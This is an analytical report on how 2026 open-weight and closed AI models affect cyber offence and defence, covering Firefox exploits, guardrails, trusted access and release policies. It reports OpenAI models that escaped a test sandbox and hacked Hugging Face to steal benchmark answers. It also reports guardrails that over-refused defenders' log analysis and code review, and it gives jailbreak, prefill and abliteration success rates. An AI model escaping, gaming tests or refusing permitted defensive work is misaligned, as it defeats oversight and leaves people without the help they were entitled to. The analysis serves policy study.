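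GLM-5.3 did this for all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours each time. An attacker with a downloaded model could therefore have attacked even people who had installed every available update, because the fix they needed hadn't been released.

But the published fixes weren't enough on their own. All six successful attacks also relied on the same unknown flaw to escape the sandbox, which the model had to find again each time, so they aren't independent evidence. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Without it, the model would have needed another way out, and nobody has shown how often it could find one.

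Mozilla's intensive search with Mythos Preview removed hundreds of flaws but left this one, which an open model could find repeatedly. The flaw was still present in every tested release, at least five months after the search.

Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and failed. The $20 Chrome exploit from Anthropic's trial is consistent with this, because it worked only against people who had not updated. Epoch AI's failure suggests that a well-defended product can remain expensive to attack after an open model catches up, though a better model or harness might still succeed against Chrome.

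Mozilla can make the gap less useful to attackers by shortening it or by revealing less about its fixes. It had already moved its small updates from a monthly schedule to a roughly weekly one. Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla also plans to stagger fixes for different layers of defence, so that an attacker who learns about a flaw in the page-handling code is less likely to find a sandbox fix published in the same week. Mozilla also holds back some of a fix's tests until users have the update, because the tests can show how to trigger the flaw.

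Many organisations can't update as quickly as Firefox users. A September post on jyn.dev argued that installing fixes had become the hard part, because critical systems often need someone on site or a slow, staged update to avoid downtime. For a hospital that can update its equipment only twice a year, the hundreds of fixes that followed Mythos Preview may have raised the risk once attackers could study those fixes with GLM-5.3.

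### Black October

In the second half of October, so many serious flaws and break-ins became public that people in the industry named the month "Black October". Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by a security company, compares what was disclosed with what attackers are known to have done:

| Incident | Fix or containment | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell, two flaws in the web language PHP | 21 October | Yes, including 24 firewalls taken over |
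| Flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression format | 21 October | Listed as exploited by CISA, with few public details |
| Four flaws in Plex Media Server | early August | Yes, to install cryptocurrency miners and other malware |
| GitLab, maximum-severity flaw | 21 October | None reported |
| GitLab, an earlier flaw | 12 October | Attempts, including against Alpine Linux |
| Eight compromised keys at eMudhra, which issues website certificates | 17 October | No misuse confirmed |

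The PHP2Shell flaws caused the most alarm. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, around 70% of websites reportedly run PHP, and the flaws could let an outsider take control of the server. GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026) explains that the flaws were in PHP itself, so website owners couldn't protect themselves by changing their own code. Details leaked well before the fix was ready. Cloudflare's chief executive said attempted attacks eventually rose from thousands before the leak to millions.

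Few of these attempts seem to have worked. An exploit for PHP2Shell has to fit the exact version of PHP and the application running on it, so one that works on one server usually fails on another. The security company Wiz had seen no complete success in its monitoring data. In the clearest case of harm, intruders combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to gain full control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls in the US, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Two of the firewalls belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

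The attack on Brotli that outsiders examined most closely may not have worked. Hacktron's *October’s Critical CVEs, Two Weeks On* reports that a security firm replayed it 50 times in a lab, and the last stage failed every time. Plex had released its fixes in early August, more than two months before CISA listed the flaws as exploited, so anyone who had updated by then was protected against them.

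Disclosure also caused problems. IBTimes UK's *'Black October' Alert* reports that government agencies and other organisations took websites offline while they checked and repaired them. PHP made no official release for its older versions, and volunteers did much of the repair work. These problems came from repairing flaws quickly, and some would have occurred even if no attacker had ever had a capable model. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) points out that a rise in reported vulnerabilities doesn't mean successful attacks have risen as much.

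### Which models were involved

Closed models used by defenders explain more of the PHP2Shell episode than open models do. The security firm Calif and Wiz found the flaws independently. Calif used OpenAI's best models in an OpenAI programme for repairing software, and Wiz used its own models. People had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible, but nobody had made it work. The leak then exposed the flaws before most users could get a fix, and OpenAI drew more attention to them by announcing the same day that it had found critical flaws in PHP.

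It is unknown who or what wrote the attackers' exploit. Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the official disclosure, but couldn't tell how the attacker had obtained the details. Dream Research, which uncovered the firewall campaign, found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' server but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. When Hacktron tested how well models could adapt a PHP2Shell exploit to a new target, the best closed models did it in hours, while the open models it tried never succeeded. That makes it less likely that an open model wrote the attackers' exploit, though a human expert could have written it or done the difficult part.

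Axios reported on 14 August that researchers at Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The attack happened before anyone could download GLM-5.3. An open-source agent is a harness that can run on a closed model, so the attack shows that attackers were automating their work by August, but not that open weights made this possible.

Open models have also helped defenders. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them rated high or critical. The company has a reason to publicise the figure, and the severity ratings may be as inflated as Claude's were. But any estimate of the harm from open weights should subtract the harm prevented when defenders used them to find and fix flaws.

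By early November, investigators had not shown that GLM-5.3 built the exploit in any publicly documented attack. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because without a developer's records, investigators would usually have to get hold of the attacker's machines to learn which model was involved.

### Would an open Mythos in April have been "fine"?

Shortly before the October disclosures, Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold, and more than a month after its weights came out, there was little public sign that much had changed. He expected that a leak would have clearly increased attacks, but by accelerating an existing trend rather than causing a sudden jump. He wrote that people who warned about open weights had made a testable prediction,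 and that it looked likely to fail.

After criticism and then Black October, Lambert published *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) on 30 October. He wrote that he largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it, and conceded that he should have said what "fine" meant. He now expected an expensive, turbulent period in which the industry had to change how it works with software, and he accepted that "fine" undersells this for anyone who hadn't seen it coming. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had described a new era of instability without predicting collapse.

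Some critics replied that nobody serious had predicted a true disaster. Lambert found a clear counterexample in Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, who had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Lambert's other examples are milder. Anthropic had warned only that the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos", which Lambert considers closer to the truth, since companies running large digital products did go through something like it.

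Part of the dispute is therefore about what "disaster" means. The evidence up to the end of October supports Lambert if the word means that power or water supplies fail across a country. Events in October came closer to meeting a less severe definition, in which criminals break into many more companies and security teams struggle to keep up, although open models may have had little to do with those events. Neither side set a threshold in advance, so the prediction was less testable than Lambert suggested.

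He makes a better point when he argues that an exploit is only one stage of an attack. To do harm with the Firefox exploit that Epoch AI built, an attacker would still need a web page to host it, a way to bring victims there, and something worth stealing on their machines. Cheaper exploits help attackers less if other stages hold them up. GLM-5.3's weaker results on whole attacks support this point.

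Lambert's argument is weakest where he reasons from August back to April. Fasano and colleagues credit Project Glasswing with giving defenders a head start before attackers had similar models. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox, large software companies had released unusually big batches of fixes, and every security team had had months of warning. If Mythos had been released openly in April, none of those fixes would have been in place. A quiet September fits both Lambert's view that the danger was exaggerated and Anthropic's view that the delay worked.

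The open-source figures modestly support Lambert's explanation. Maintainers had fixed less than 2% of Anthropic's candidate flaws by early September, so repairs can't explain the lack of attacks on the rest. If the unfixed flaws had been easy to find and profitable to exploit, attackers with GLM-5.3 should have caused visible damage through them, but apparently they hadn't. Many of the flaws may be hard to exploit remotely or less serious than Claude estimated, in which case attackers with an open Mythos would have struggled to use them in April too.

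The same reasoning doesn't apply to browsers and operating systems, whose makers did fix a lot. For these, Epoch AI's result supports Anthropic's side. If an open model could still attack a fully updated Firefox for $1,000 after all of Mozilla's work, a similar model would probably have found it easier in April, when Mozilla would have been starting its biggest round of repairs just as attackers were starting too.

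### What a short record can show

There is no direct evidence of what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to the public in April, and no other case is a close substitute. A public release would have helped both attackers and defenders. Attackers would have had a strong model while more than 99% of the flaws it had found were unpatched. But every defender would have had it too, including the volunteers and small companies that Project Glasswing left out, and Anthropic's competitors might have repaired their own products sooner.

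The record is also very short. Lambert's original claim rested on little more than a month of evidence, and by 5 December GLM-5.3's weights had been available for 14 to 16 weeks. Criminals need time to build a new model into their work, and victims often learn about an intrusion late. In October, people were discussing a compromise of AOMEI, a maker of backup software, whose update servers had delivered malware between April and July. Attacks using GLM-5.3 that began in September could easily still be unknown.

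A count of incidents can't separate the effect of open weights from everything else that changed between August and October. Closed models improved, defenders disclosed many more flaws, and attackers gained experience with all kinds of AI. The absence of a jump in attacks after August therefore doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 was harmless, and a jump could have had other causes.

Comparing different software over the same months would be more informative. If withholding gave real protection, attackers with open models should do worse against products that Glasswing partners repaired thoroughly than against similar products that nobody scanned. VulnCheck's finding that attackers had used only 2 of 442 published flaws is a small start, but the comparison also requires knowing how often attackers used similar flaws that Anthropic had no part in finding.

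## What guardrails on closed models still achieve

Unlike withholding, guardrails let everyone use a model but block some requests. Since GLM-5.3 arrived in August 2026, attackers have been able to build exploits without a closed model, so guardrails mainly stop people who need more help than GLM-5.3 gives them. Guardrails also obstruct defenders, some of whom turned to open models in 2026 for that reason.

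### One model with two sets of rules

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with guardrails, while Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber guardrails lifted, went only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing.

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user is notified. Someone who wants help with an attack therefore gets, at best, the help Opus 4.8 can give. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, the September version, the classifiers triggered so consistently that the model performed almost exactly as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic expected its classifiers to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions.

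The check has two stages. A probe reads the model's internal calculations and picks out any traffic that looks related to cybersecurity. A second AI model then examines that traffic and decides, together with the probe's verdict, whether to block it. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Fable 5's intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, hiding from security software | Block |
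| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems), finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, installing fixes, log analysis, incident response | Allow |

Anthropic deliberately blocks many low-risk requests as what it calls a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so fewer dangerous ones do. This mostly affects harmless users, because there are far more of them than attackers. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 cyber requests comes from an attacker, and that a classifier blocks 99% of those but also 2% of harmless requests. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 99 of the 100 from attackers and about 2,000 harmless ones, so about 95% of the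 blocked requests would be harmless.

The guardrails held up well in early tests. Bug bounty participants spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that unlocks a whole class of harmful requests, though AISI made progress towards one in a short testing period. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly gave Fable 5 realistic, multi-step exploitation work, and said in Information Age's *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public* that the model handed every turn to Opus 4.8. Anthropic aims to make universal jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can detect attackers before they do much harm, but it doesn't expect to prevent every one.

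### Trusted access

A classifier screens the content of a request without identifying the person who made it. A security tester and a criminal may want the same exploit for the same server, but only the tester has the owner's permission. Trusted access programmes try to supply this missing information by vetting users.

OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Willison (2026) describes an identity check in which users submit a photo of a government-issued ID, with a separate application for the most permissive tools. By May, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), there were three levels:

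| Level | Intended users | Exploit for a published flaw | Running it against a named live server |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, default | Everyone | Refuses and offers safer help | Not shown |
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Verified defenders | Writes and tests it | Refuses and offers a safe check |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected specialists, such as penetration testers | Not shown | Builds the attack tool and tests it locally |

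The last two columns come from examples that OpenAI published. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and it isn't meant to be much more capable. In return, OpenAI requires stronger verification and closer monitoring. Even verified defenders at the middle level can't get help with stealing passwords, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems. From June, individual users of the most permissive models also had to protect their accounts against phishing, since a criminal who stole a trusted account would get its permissions.

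Vetting can confirm who someone is more easily than whether they have permission to attack a particular server. OpenAI says it needs better checks on targets and authorisation, among other things, before it can widen access.

Anthropic has a comparable scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which it extended in the autumn to Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Any business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also use Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos to scan the customer's code for flaws and suggest fixes. Customers can't ask Mythos for anything else through this product.

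### Refusals by open and closed models

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, compared how often GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused dangerous tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks that could have harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it.

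The two models were only a few months apart in ability, so the comparison shows how much a developer's choices matter. Z.ai could have protected its hosted service better by training GLM-5.2 to refuse more, but anyone with the weights can cheaply remove an open model's guardrails.

Guardrails also differ between closed models. According to The Next Web, testers at the non-profit FAR.AI got past the guardrails of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with hundreds of universal jailbreaks. An attacker whom Claude turns away can try those models before downloading an open-weight one. The protection from one company's guardrails therefore depends partly on those of its closed competitors, although they can fix a jailbreak once they learn about it.

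### Who is still stopped

Lack of hardware is a weak barrier to casual attackers. Few would pay roughly $1,000 a day for the chips to run GLM-5.3, but they can buy access by the token from a company that already runs the model. When Anthropic had GLM-5.3-Flash build a Chrome exploit, the work cost about $20 at Z.ai's prices. A hosting company can monitor and ban customers, as OpenAI or Anthropic can, but many companies can host the same weights, and an attacker needs only one that doesn't monitor its customers closely.

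Guardrails probably do the most good against unskilled attackers. An expert can use a model for one difficult stage and do the rest by hand, while a beginner needs the model to carry out the whole attack. Open models are weakest at completing whole attacks. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 completed none of the long attack scenarios. It often got through the reconnaissance or an early exploit but failed to use that progress to go further. GLM-5.3 later completed three of 13, still far behind the best closed models.

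The essay *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* similarly argues that using Mythos instead of GLM-5.2 would give a large advantage to an amateur but a fairly small one to a hostile state with hundreds of experts.

Long attacks are also harder to hide from a classifier than single questions. If each of 32 steps had only a 10% chance of being flagged, and the steps were independent, the whole attack would escape notice with a probability of

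0.9^32 ≈ 3%

The steps aren't independent, because a trick that fools the classifier once will often fool it again. A universal jailbreak might work on all 32 steps. A flag doesn't necessarily end the attack, since Opus 4.8 may answer some of the diverted requests. Still, an amateur would have to keep a jailbreak working for hours while the developer looks for patterns across requests.

Guardrails still hinder attackers who want a stronger model than the open ones. GLM-5.3 roughly matches Mythos Preview at building exploits, but newer closed models are better. In Anthropic's ExploitBench tests, GLM-5.3 built full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, while Mythos 5.1, the unguarded version of Fable 5.1, did so in 222. An attacker who got past Fable 5.1's guardrails would therefore succeed more than four times as often as one using GLM-5.3, the best open model tested.

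Some attackers can make up for a weaker model's low success rate by making more attempts, but only if the model can sometimes do the task. As long as open models remain months behind, each new closed model will also have capabilities they lack, which guardrails can help keep from attackers.

Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable and Mythos for 30 days, except for some business customers with other arrangements. As Saxe pointed out, a criminal who runs an open model leaves no such record. Fear of being identified probably does more to push careful attackers towards open models than to make them give up. The records are more useful for catching careless attackers.

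Guardrails may also delay the next open model by making closed models harder to copy. Fable's classifiers screen for both cyber misuse and distillation, which is training another model on its outputs. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the methods in Fable 5.2 cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99%. The effect on open models' exploit skill is probably smaller, since GLM-5.3 seems to have learned most of that skill from practice.

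### Which models attackers choose

Guardrails on closed models would matter less if attackers had largely moved to open ones, but known cases don't settle whether they have. The hacker Uren describes, who broke into at least 14 companies, evidently found two older closed models useful despite their guardrails, and the records that using them created didn't deter him. The open-source agents in the attack on Taiwan's government may also have run on a closed model.

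The known cases probably also overstate attackers' use of closed models. Anthropic can search its own records for abuse of Claude, but nobody has equivalent records for GLM-5.3 running on a private machine. The incidents that AI developers discover would therefore mostly involve closed models even if half of all attackers used open ones.

Victims usually can't tell what kind of model an attacker used. Hugging Face, the model-hosting site, had a log of more than 17,000 actions from an intrusion in July 2026, but said in its first public account that it didn't know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken closed model or an open one, and it turned out that the attacker had used neither.

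### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's servers. Over a weekend, it collected passwords and keys and moved into several groups of internal machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff first tried to analyse the log with closed models from commercial providers. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

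Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the log, which mentioned stolen credentials, inside the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

Hugging Face has an interest in open models and had already argued in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) that they give defenders access to what attackers can use. But it added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models.

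Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on ExploitGym with its usual classifiers switched off. The models escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. OpenAI afterwards added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme.

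The closed models that launched the attack were running without their normal guardrails. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. OpenAI is judging its own product, but the conclusion is plausible because the models made thousands of obviously hostile moves. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026), Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who co-founded Coursera, treats the case as a victory for open models, stressing that closed models launched the attack and other closed models then failed to help with the defence. He is right about the defence, but the attack did not test the guardrails that closed models normally run with.

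Blocking Hugging Face was a mistake by Anthropic's own categories, which list log analysis and incident response as benign. Trusted access could have prevented the block only if Hugging Face had applied beforehand, because a victim can't wait for an identity check while an intruder is moving through its network.

### Other complaints from defenders

The complaints had started as soon as Fable 5 came out. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's security group X-Force, saying the model rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking it to write secure code set off the classifiers.

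In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026), Ng describes asking Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to check his team's open-source program, OpenWorker, for security flaws. One stopped partway, and the other tried to pass the work to a weaker model. The team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

Ng saw no security benefit in stopping people from checking their own code. But OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker could submit it with the same request and claim to be its author. This is a weak reason to refuse when the attacker can also run Kimi K3. The refusal then barely hinders the attacker, and a defender who doesn't know about the open model may skip the review.

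The security company Hacktron is more worried about limits that users can't see than about outright blocks. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini write that a block is at least transparent, but if a model does worse work without telling the user, a defender may conclude that the code is safe.

Testers ran eight models in Hacktron's own harness on a web application with 15 recently fixed flaws. Opus 4.8 found six, fewer than the open-weight DeepSeek V4 (eight) and GLM-5.2 (seven), and far fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 (11). The testers guess that guardrails held Opus back, or that it wrongly dismissed real flaws it had found. A difference of one or two flaws in a single application is weak evidence that Opus is worse than the open models. The gap between Opus and Sonnet 4.6 is harder to attribute to chance, but it doesn't show that guardrails were the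 cause.

At launch, Anthropic hid one of Fable 5's limits, a restriction on requests about developing advanced AI models. It later made the limit visible, and a spokesperson admitted that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had said from the start that it would notify users when the cyber classifiers intervened, but hiding one limit gives customers a reason to suspect others.

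### How the developers responded

At launch, Anthropic's Dianne Penn acknowledged that some harmless requests would "end up being blocked initially" (Nolan, 2026). She said the company wanted to release the model quickly and improve the guardrails afterwards.

Fable 5's guardrails became stricter for a few weeks after Amazon researchers reported a way around them and the US government imposed export controls. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also flagged more ordinary coding and debugging.

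The first large reduction came with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Anthropic also began to let everyone search source code for flaws, but still blocked searches of compiled programs, the form in which companies usually ship software when they want to keep its source code private. Defenders normally have the source code of their own products and attackers often don't, so this rule separates the two groups better than a ban on finding flaws does.

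In November, Fable 5.2 cut cyber blocks by about another 60%, according to Help Net Security. If this reduction and the earlier one applied to the same user, about a sixth of the original blocks would remain. Anthropic says the guardrails are as robust as before. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation, so security professionals who do that work need Mythos or another model.

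Overblocking has a commercial cost too. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic also can't monitor what a customer does after moving to a self-hosted open model.

### Relaxing guardrails as open models catch up

The Amazon episode shows how little some guardrails protect. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, wrote in a post quoted by The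 Record that what the researchers did was ordinary defensive work, not a bypass.

Anthropic already judges some requests by what other models can do. Its rules allow Fable to find software flaws that other widely available models can find, so the range of permitted requests should grow whenever an open model improves. Anthropic has proposed rating jailbreaks in a similar way, by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools. Before the Log4Shell flaw became known in 2021, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

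Others want to loosen restrictions further. Ng quotes David Sacks, who sees no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle "without issue". *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* proposes widening access to a model like Mythos 5 in steps, first to Glasswing partners, then to all security teams once important software is better protected, and finally to everyone, with light guardrails.

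These proposals differ on when to remove a block. Under Sacks' rule, a developer should remove it once a Chinese model can do the task. Under the essay's proposal, the developer would keep it until defenders have repaired their software. That condition fits the purpose of a head start better, but it is much harder to measure. By November, maintainers had fixed only 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, while large companies had fixed many of their own, so a developer would have to decide whose repairs count.

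Sacks' rule works well for log analysis and routine searches for flaws, where a block adds almost no protection. Lifting the block may even improve safety slightly, because a careless attacker who uses a closed model leaves a record. The rule works badly for exploits because it ignores how reliably each model can build them. GLM-5.3 can build exploits, so the rule would unblock exploit requests on Fable 5.1 as well, even though Fable 5.1's underlying model succeeds in 54% of attempts and GLM-5.3 in 12%.

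Anthropic could use its system of passing requests to an older model to keep its newest model off exploit work. An older model only as capable as the best open model could answer those requests with fewer restrictions, and Anthropic could replace it with a stronger one as open models improved. Defenders would get at least the capability that attackers can download, and attackers would gain little.

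Fable 5.2 still passes blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8, as Fable 5 did in June. In the Japanese institute's test, Opus 4.8 reached the top tier on one of 41 flaws and GLM-5.3 on eight, although Opus 4.8's own guardrails may have lowered its score. A defender without trusted access who needs to check whether a flaw is exploitable would probably do better with the free GLM-5.3.

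## How release decisions take open models into account

A developer that expects others to match its model has to decide how long to withhold the model and what to do once they catch up. OpenAI faced this decision in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote passable English. Developers have since addressed part of this decision in written policies, and governments have begun to intervene.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a small version, because it worried that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. OpenAI called this a staged release and used the time to study misuse and ways of detecting machine-written text.

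In August, before OpenAI had finished releasing its model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two students at Brown University, published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that if they could do it, so could people with bad intentions. Their copy came about six months after OpenAI's announcement, which is close to the lags between closed and open models in 2026. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also built a version but decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI, which made little difference once Gokaslan and Cohen had published theirs.

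OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model about eleven weeks after the copy appeared and reported no strong evidence of misuse. This case is a poor guide to cyber models because GPT-2 couldn't do much harm, and because people had no equivalent of a software update to install before the copy appeared.

### Policies on rivals' releases

The largest developers now have written rules for models with dangerous abilities. These rules are hard to apply when a rival has already released a model with the same ability and no guardrails.

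OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers this in a section on marginal risk. Since April 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions:

- OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that the risks have changed.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
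- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The last condition is easy to meet when the rival's model is open-weight, because anyone can remove the refusals from a downloaded model and almost any working guardrail is more protective than that. The condition on overall harm matters far more, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy also allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, notes in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that the company had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. TIME reported in February that version 3.0 of the policy committed Anthropic to match or surpass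 competitors' safety efforts. The strength of a promise to match competitors depends on how much those competitors do. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, the company's adoption of its own measures could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because some measures protect society only if everyone takes them. Meta's framework from the same month reserved its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, such as an automated break-in at a well-protected company. If attackers could already do this with a rival's model, Meta could argue that its own model no longer met the definition.

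There is a good case for such exceptions, because a guardrail on an ability that anyone can download mostly inconveniences defenders. Hugging Face discovered this when closed models refused to analyse its attack logs. Without an exception, a policy would require developers to keep guardrails that no longer protect anyone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to make commitments it won't follow.

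GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI's clause drew criticism when it came out (Fortune, 2025). The danger is that every developer cites the others to justify its own release. Suppose each may release a model without guardrails if it is at most 20% better at building exploits than the best unguarded model already available. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but after five releases at that limit, the best unguarded model is about 2.5 times as good as the original one (1.2^5 ≈ 2.5).

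Developers could avoid this by measuring added risk from a fixed date instead of from the latest release. They could also report total risk alongside their own contribution. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's Risk Reports are meant to include both, even when a model poses serious risks but adds little to what rivals have already released.

GLM-5.3 gave OpenAI an obvious occasion to use its clause, but the company was tightening its rules at the time. A week before the GLM-5.3 launch, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capability, the highest level in its framework, in its upcoming Astra model. Three days later, it extended access to more security partners in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). Anthropic loosened Fable's guardrails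 on 1 September, shortly after GLM-5.3's weights came out, but continued to block exploit development.

### Z.ai's two weeks

An open-weight developer needs more evidence before release than a closed one because, as AISI points out, it can't tighten the guardrails or withdraw the model afterwards.

Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after the launch on 14 August, but noze's *GLM-5.3* dates their release to 25 August, so the delay was probably only 11 days. In the meantime, selected partners could use the model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai planned to limit its most sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners. But Z.ai could enforce that limit only on its own service.

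Z.ai used some of the delay to strengthen the model's safeguards. Baptista and Chen report that these included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training carries over to a downloaded copy, and it didn't last long. Kumari describes how Anthropic tested it:

| Method | How often GLM-5.3 went along with the request |
|---|---|
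| Plain malicious request | Refused |
| Presenting the request as an authorised security exercise | 64% |
| Writing the start of the model's reasoning for it | 92% |
| Editing the weights to remove refusals ("abliteration") | 100% |

On two of three sets of harmful requests, abliteration cut the refusal rate from over 90% to 2 or 3%. The edited model's general scientific ability stayed broadly similar. Several developers published such versions within days of the release, so an attacker didn't need to know how to make one.

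The delay was also short compared with the time repairs take. In May, open-source maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw that Anthropic had reported. If they worked at the same speed in August, the average fix for a flaw reported on launch day would not have been ready when the weights came out, and users would still have had to install it afterward. Under the earlier formula for the value of withholding, even a two-week delay avoids only about 7% of the harm if repairs are fast.

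The British and American institutes showed with Kimi K3 that eleven days is long enough for a first round of outside testing. But CAISI's results for GLM-5.3 came out about three weeks after the weights, too late to affect the decision to publish them. Rushed testing can also mislead developers. A problem with the test harness lowered the Japanese institute's first score for GLM-5.3, and a developer relying on that score could have wrongly concluded that the model was safe to publish.

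A smaller version of the model may have been available before the delay ended. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash but not yet those of the full model. Flash built the $20 Chrome exploit, and by 2 September it had about 441,000 downloads, compared with 94,000 for the full model. If Z.ai wanted to give defenders time, it should have delayed the release of both models.

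A longer delay could have prevented more harm. No other open model is known to have matched GLM-5.3 by the end of October, so waiting another two months would probably have kept models with this level of exploit ability from being freely downloadable for that long. That would have avoided about 26% of the harm if repairs were fast, but only about 4% if they were slow.

### The licence and the choice of training

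GLM-5.3's licence has an unusual condition that requires some large companies to pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. It applies to companies that host the model and give third parties substantial control over it, if they and their affiliates had more than $10 billion in revenue over any 12 months. It does not apply to products that only build the model into particular features, or to services that forward requests to another host. For everyone else, the licence works much like the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

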